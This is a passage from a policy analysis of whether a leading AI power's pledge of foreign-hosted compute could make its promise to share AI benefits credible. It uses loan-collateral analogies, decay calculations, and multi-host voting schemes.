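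Growth may never be that fast, because more capable AI can't shorten a planning inquiry, and power plants take time to build even with plenty of robots. But at today's growth rates, the leader would still reach the same position a few years later.

### The period in which the pledge binds

The pledge starts to bind when the chips are running and stops when the pledged share is too small to deter a breach. If the share starts at s₀ and the smallest share that deters is m, the pledge binds for

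ln(s₀ ÷ m) ÷ (g − h) years.

Suppose the leader breaks its promise unless it stands to lose at least a tenth of its compute. With 2.5-fold growth and nothing added to the pledged sites, the pledge would last as follows:

| Share of the leader's compute pledged at the start | How long the pledge binds |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | Not at all |
| 25% | 12 months |
| 50% | 21 months |
| 100% | 30 months |

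Even a leader that put all its chips abroad and then built all new ones at home could safely break its promise after two and a half years. By the same test, Stargate UAE would bind OpenAI for about eight months in 2028 and would never bind the United States.

The 10% minimum is a guess. If losing 1% were enough to deter the leader, each of these periods would be two and a half years longer. But the minimum probably rises as the gain from a breach grows, which would shorten the periods.

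Suppose an agreement is signed in 2027, the pledged sites open in 2029 with a quarter of the leader's compute, and the pledge binds until 2030. If the leader becomes dominant in 2032, the sites will by then hold less than 2% of its compute, and it could recover from losing them in about a week. The partners would have protected their access in 2029 and perhaps gained some useful experience with the models, but the pledge would not protect the income and the say they were promised for the years after 2032.

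An intelligence explosion in 2029 would fall within the period, so the pledge might give the partners access to the new models while the leader was still racing, which could be worth a lot to them. But the leader could keep sharing until the race was over, then stop once it had enough new compute at home.

The pledge would last longer if the leader's compute grew more slowly. At 30% a year, a 25% pledge would bind for three and a half years. But dominance would probably also arrive later, and a slower shift in power leaves more room for an ordinary agreement, as Powell found. Whether growth is fast or slow, the pledge works best while chips are scarce and the leader can't get enough of them without its partners' factories. That is also when the leader has the most reason to keep its promise even without a pledge.

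## What terms would make the pledge last longer, and would a leader accept them?

Banks and investment funds already accept AI chips as security for loans. Because the chips soon lose much of their value, lenders protect themselves mainly by getting repaid quickly. A leader's partners could likewise collect the promised benefits early, but some of those benefits won't exist for years.

### How lenders cope with ageing chips

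CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has published the terms of several such loans. Its *Credit Agreement* (2026) covers a loan of up to $3.1 billion that a subsidiary took out in May 2026 to buy chips and related equipment. The subsidiary could draw the money in stages until the end of September. Funding required the equipment to be at or near the site and the halls that would house it to have power.

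After September, the subsidiary repays part of the loan every month on a fixed schedule. The interest rate is 4.5 percentage points above a standard overnight rate. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*, the loan runs for about five and a half years. Equal repayments would therefore be roughly $50 million a month.

Lenders cap CoreWeave's chip-backed loans at a percentage of the purchase price, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so the loans pay for only part of the equipment. The blogger lesbarclays, in *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, gives a simplified example of how a lender might set the amount. An H100 that costs $35,000 to $40,000 new might fetch $20,000 to $25,000 in a fairly quick sale, and the lender advances 50 to 60% of that. At the midpoints of these ranges, the loan is about $12,400, a third of the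 new price. The resale value could fall by 45% before it no longer covered the loan.

The lenders have a first claim on almost everything CoreWeave's subsidiary owns, including its chips, bank accounts and contracts with two large customers. If a serious breach allows either side to end one of those contracts, a "cash trap" holds money back for the lenders. After a default, the interest on overdue sums rises by two percentage points, and the lenders can demand early repayment of the whole loan. CoreWeave guarantees the debt. If all this fails, the lenders can take the chips and sell them.

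Lenders seem to rely more on the borrower's customers than on the chips. Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026) reports that CoreWeave has paid 2.25 percentage points above the overnight rate when a hyperscaler's contract backed the loan, and 4.5 to 5.5 points above it with weaker customers, for broadly the same hardware. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* notes that faster chips displace the old ones every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. A host state would have no paying customer to rely on and no court to enforce the leader's promise, so its security would be almost entirely the chips.

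Another company can guarantee the value of the chips. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to raise $35 billion for chips that it would lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for less than the outstanding debt, their maker, Broadcom, would cover the difference. But a slump in AI that stopped Anthropic from paying would hurt Broadcom too, so Chicago Booth considers the guarantee weakest when the lenders would need it.

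Allied chip suppliers could back a sharing promise in a similar way, by agreeing to stop deliveries if the leader broke it. They would face the same problem as Broadcom's creditors, because the leader would be most tempted to break its promise once it could manage without their supplies.

### Delivering the benefits before the pledge fades

CoreWeave pays down its chip-backed debt as the chips age. It took out its first big loan of this kind, for up to $2.3 billion, in 2023. It owed $2.01 billion on that loan at the end of 2024 and $1.55 billion a year later, a fall of 23%. In lesbarclays' example, the chips lose 20 to 30% of their value a year, so the collateral loses value at roughly the same rate as the debt shrinks.

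A sharing promise would need a similar schedule. Suppose the leader would lose 40 by delivering all the promised benefits and 100 if the pledged site were shut down, and the host state would shut it down after a breach with probability 0.5. The leader's expected loss from a breach is then 50 at first, and it halves every nine months along with the site's share of the leader's compute. To keep the promise believable, the value of the benefits still owed must never exceed this expected loss, so the leader could have at most 25 left to deliver after nine months.

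| Months since the pledge began | Expected loss from a breach | Benefits the leader must have delivered, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 9 | 25 | 15 |
| 18 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| 27 | 6.3 | 33.8 |
| 36 | 3.1 | 36.9 |

The leader would have to deliver more than two thirds of the benefits within 18 months. It could do that with money, company shares or the weights of existing models, but in 2028 it can't hand over a model it will build in 2032. The pledge therefore suits a short promise, such as two years of access to new models, much better than a permanent share of the wealth from AI.

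Lenders charge more when a loan outlasts the contracts behind it. In August 2026, CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6 billion for about five years against customer contracts that average three years. It pays 5.5 percentage points above the overnight rate, more than on its other recent loans, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). In the final two years of the loan, the lenders depend on CoreWeave renewing those contracts or finding new customers. Partners who agreed to wait for benefits until after the pledge had weakened would take a similar risk and could ask for a larger share in return.

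### A minimum share abroad

To stop the pledge from fading, the agreement could require the leader to keep a fixed share of its compute in host states and add more as its total grows. MacAskill's plan for a joint AI project sets this share at half. If the required share is s and total compute grows from T to k × T in a year, the leader must add

s × (k − 1) × T

abroad, plus replacements for any chips it retires there. Suppose the share is 20% and the leader's total triples from 100 to 300. The leader has to go from 20 units abroad to 60, so it adds 40 there and 160 at home. It doesn't have to build more in total, but it has to put a fifth of each year's new compute in someone else's territory.

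At the scale of the United States, this is a lot of compute. The table starts from the earlier estimate of 36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and assumes that the total triples every year, slightly faster than the recent rate of 2.5 times a year.

| End of year | US total (millions of H100-equivalents) | 20% share abroad | Added abroad that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 36 | 7.2 | – |
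| 2027 | 108 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| 2028 | 324 | 64.8 | 43.2 |

The 2027 addition is about seven times the compute planned for all of Stargate UAE and would cost around $270 billion at that project's prices. The 2028 addition is 21 times as large as Stargate UAE.

The leader could evade the rule by hiding some of its compute at home, which would make the foreign share look larger than it was. It could also break its promise just before a top-up was due. With annual top-ups, the foreign share would have fallen from 20% to 7.7% by then, because all the compute added since the last top-up would be at home. With quarterly top-ups, it would never fall below 16%. If the agreement treated a missed top-up as a breach, the host states could act while they still had most of their leverage. The leader would presumably attribute the delay to supply problems, such as a shortage of electrical transformers.

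A constant share keeps the pledge from shrinking, but it doesn't stop the leader from recovering quickly. If the leader's compute triples every year, it can make up for a 20% loss in two to two and a half months, whether the loss happens in 2027 or 2035. If AI later lets the leader double its compute every month, recovery takes ten days at most.

### Keeping important work there

A site with a fifth of the leader's compute may do much less than a fifth of its valuable work. The agreement could therefore require the leader to train some of its best models in host states, or to serve a fixed share of its paying customers from there. A revenue target would be easier to check, because the host's tax office could compare the site's earnings with the company's total.

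The leader could evade a training requirement by running the same job at home as well, which would be expensive while chips were scarce, or by regularly sending home copies of the unfinished model, which would cost almost nothing. A revenue target is harder to fake, but the leader could still move its customers to other data centers within days of deciding to break the promise.

Requiring the leader to give, say, 90 days' notice before moving major work would allow the host time to respond. Loan agreements similarly restrict the borrower's right to sell pledged equipment. A lender can count the chips, but a host state can't see the leader copy a model, so the notice would have to cover events the host can observe, such as a long fall in power use or the end of a maintenance contract.

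Such a rule could make warning signs much more informative. In the earlier example, a sharp fall in power use meant only a 14% chance that the leader was preparing a breach, because most such falls had innocent causes. If the leader announced nine tenths of the innocent falls in advance and none of the others, an unannounced fall would mean a 62% chance of a breach. A leader that wanted to cheat could announce a false reason, so the host might also need the right to inspect the site.

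### Several hosts instead of one

A single host might seize the site without cause, accept a bribe or give in to threats. The leader could instead divide the pledged compute among five hosts, which would all shut their sites if at least three voted to do so. Suppose each host decides independently, with a 50% chance of voting for a shutdown after a real breach and a 15% chance of doing so without cause. The chance of a shutdown after a breach would still be 50%, but the chance of a wrongful shutdown would drop to 2.7%.

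The earlier arrangement with one host failed because the leader gained 40 by breaking its promise but had an expected loss of only 35. Dividing the compute among five hosts raises that loss to about 47, which is more than the gain. It also protects the compute better against outside attack.

The leader would try to win over some hosts with private deals, or choose hosts that depended on it from the start. If each host's chance of voting for a shutdown after a breach fell to 40%, the chance of reaching three votes would be 32% and the incentive would drop to 29. Hosts that lost the vote might also leave their sites running. If only three of the five sites shut down, the leader would lose about 60 instead of 100, and the promise would fail again.

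### Limits on spare capacity at home

A leader with idle chips at home can use them to replace the pledged ones immediately. The agreement could limit such reserves, although Plan A would deliberately let the United States and China keep some compute in cold storage. A leader could get around the limit by giving its reserve chips unimportant work that it could drop at any moment, or by renting chips from other businesses after the breach.

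New data centers are a bigger loophole, because a fast-growing leader has several times as much capacity under construction as it has running. The agreement could close part of this loophole by letting the leader open new capacity at home only as it opens a proportionate amount abroad, so that the foreign share never falls between top-ups. To keep a 20% share, the leader would have to open one unit abroad for every four at home.

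But the slowest host would hold up construction in the leader's own country. German data centers take about a year and a half longer than American ones, so the United States might have to leave finished buildings empty while it waited for Germany. A government that thought it was racing China would probably refuse, or insist on an exemption for military sites, which it could then extend to any site by classifying it as military.

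### Why a leader would resist

The Brookings paper of August 2026 explains why building frontier data centers abroad could weaken the United States. Foreign intelligence services, criminals or employees could steal model weights, sabotage the site or gain hidden access to its systems. Such attacks could speed up China's progress and make the models unreliable for critical uses. Requiring the leader to do its best work abroad would increase this danger, since its most valuable weights would be there.

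Brookings also worries that a host government might legally force a company to hand over data or change how it runs the site. Even close allies have laws that don't always fit American interests. Hosts would gain leverage that is hard to undo, because moving data centers home is expensive. Brookings compares this to the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips, and suggests that the United States might have to take on new military commitments to protect the data centers. Its other main concern is physical attack, as in the Iranian strikes.

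The pledge can back a promise to share because the host has legal power over the data centers and the leader depends on them. The risk of theft or outside attack doesn't strengthen the pledge, so both sides would gain from better security against them. But tighter security can weaken the pledge if it stops the host's officials from entering the site or seeing what runs there, because they then can't check that the leader is doing important work there.

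According to Brookings, whether foreign hosting is acceptable depends on the host, the operator and the kind of work. It plans further papers on how likely and serious each danger is. American officials would therefore have reason to demand safeguards, but the paper doesn't estimate how much a pledge would reduce American security.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more enthusiastic about building abroad. Egan (2025), in the CNAS study *Global Compute and National Security*, recommends training the most advanced models only in the United States and its closest allies, and giving other partners less powerful computing. Egan names Britain and Australia as trusted partners for frontier work, and wants safeguards to stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute.

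If Washington followed this advice, most hosts would hold compute that the leader could do without fairly easily. Britain and Australia might hold something more valuable, but they cooperate so closely with the United States on defence and intelligence that they might hesitate to shut it down. They would also be unlikely to seize it without cause, so Washington might accept them more readily than a host with fewer ties.

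Egan wants American compute abroad partly because it would give the United States leverage over other countries. Replacing data centers and chips is so costly that countries rarely want to change suppliers. As an example of such leverage, Egan cites the SWIFT payment network, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American pressure. Allies might see from the same example why they need a pledge.

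A foreign data center can give both sides leverage, because the leader can withdraw its models and the host can cut the power. The side that can manage longer without the other has the advantage. A leader that kept 20% of its compute abroad and tripled its total compute every year could make up for a shutdown in about two months. A country that relied on the leader's models in its hospitals and factories might take much longer to find good replacements.

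### Why it might accept

The leader also has practical reasons to build abroad. In parts of the United States, a grid connection takes years. Brookings reports that some counties have stopped new data centers and that several state legislatures are considering statewide bans with bipartisan support. Other countries offer electricity, subsidies and faster permits. The time saved can be small, though, because the United States is one of the fastest places to get power to a new site.

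The companies also need money. The five largest American cloud companies invested about $380 billion in 2025 and planned roughly twice that for 2026, according to Chicago Booth. They sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Gulf governments can supply capital and sites.

These are good reasons to build data centers abroad, but the leader can do so without accepting a minimum share or letting its hosts vote on a shutdown. The United States got electricity and investment from the UAE without offering either term. Partners are in a better position to demand such terms if they supply something the leader can't easily get elsewhere, such as lithography machines, advanced memory or support against China.

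Egan warns that even close allies are becoming wary of American economic pressure, and that some want compute that doesn't come from the United States. China could offer it. Huawei still has about 30% of the world market for telecoms equipment, despite an American campaign against it. A believable promise of access might persuade allies to stay with American suppliers.

Whether the leader accepts depends on how much it values the partners' help and how much it trusts its hosts. Suppose the help is worth 60 to the leader, and it loses 40 by keeping the promise and 10 from extra security and the risk of theft. With a single host, a 15% chance of wrongful seizure adds an expected loss of 15, so even a sincere leader would lose 5 by signing. With five hosts that vote, the expected loss from wrongful shutdowns is only 2.7, so the leader would gain 7.3.

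A leader that signed the five-host agreement and then broke its promise would save the 40 but expect to lose 50 in a shutdown, so it would gain nothing overall. Signing would therefore be some evidence that it meant to keep its word. But if the leader learned to make more of its own chips and the partners' help fell in value to 50, even a sincere leader would lose 2.7 by signing. The partners would therefore have to settle the terms while the leader still needed their help.
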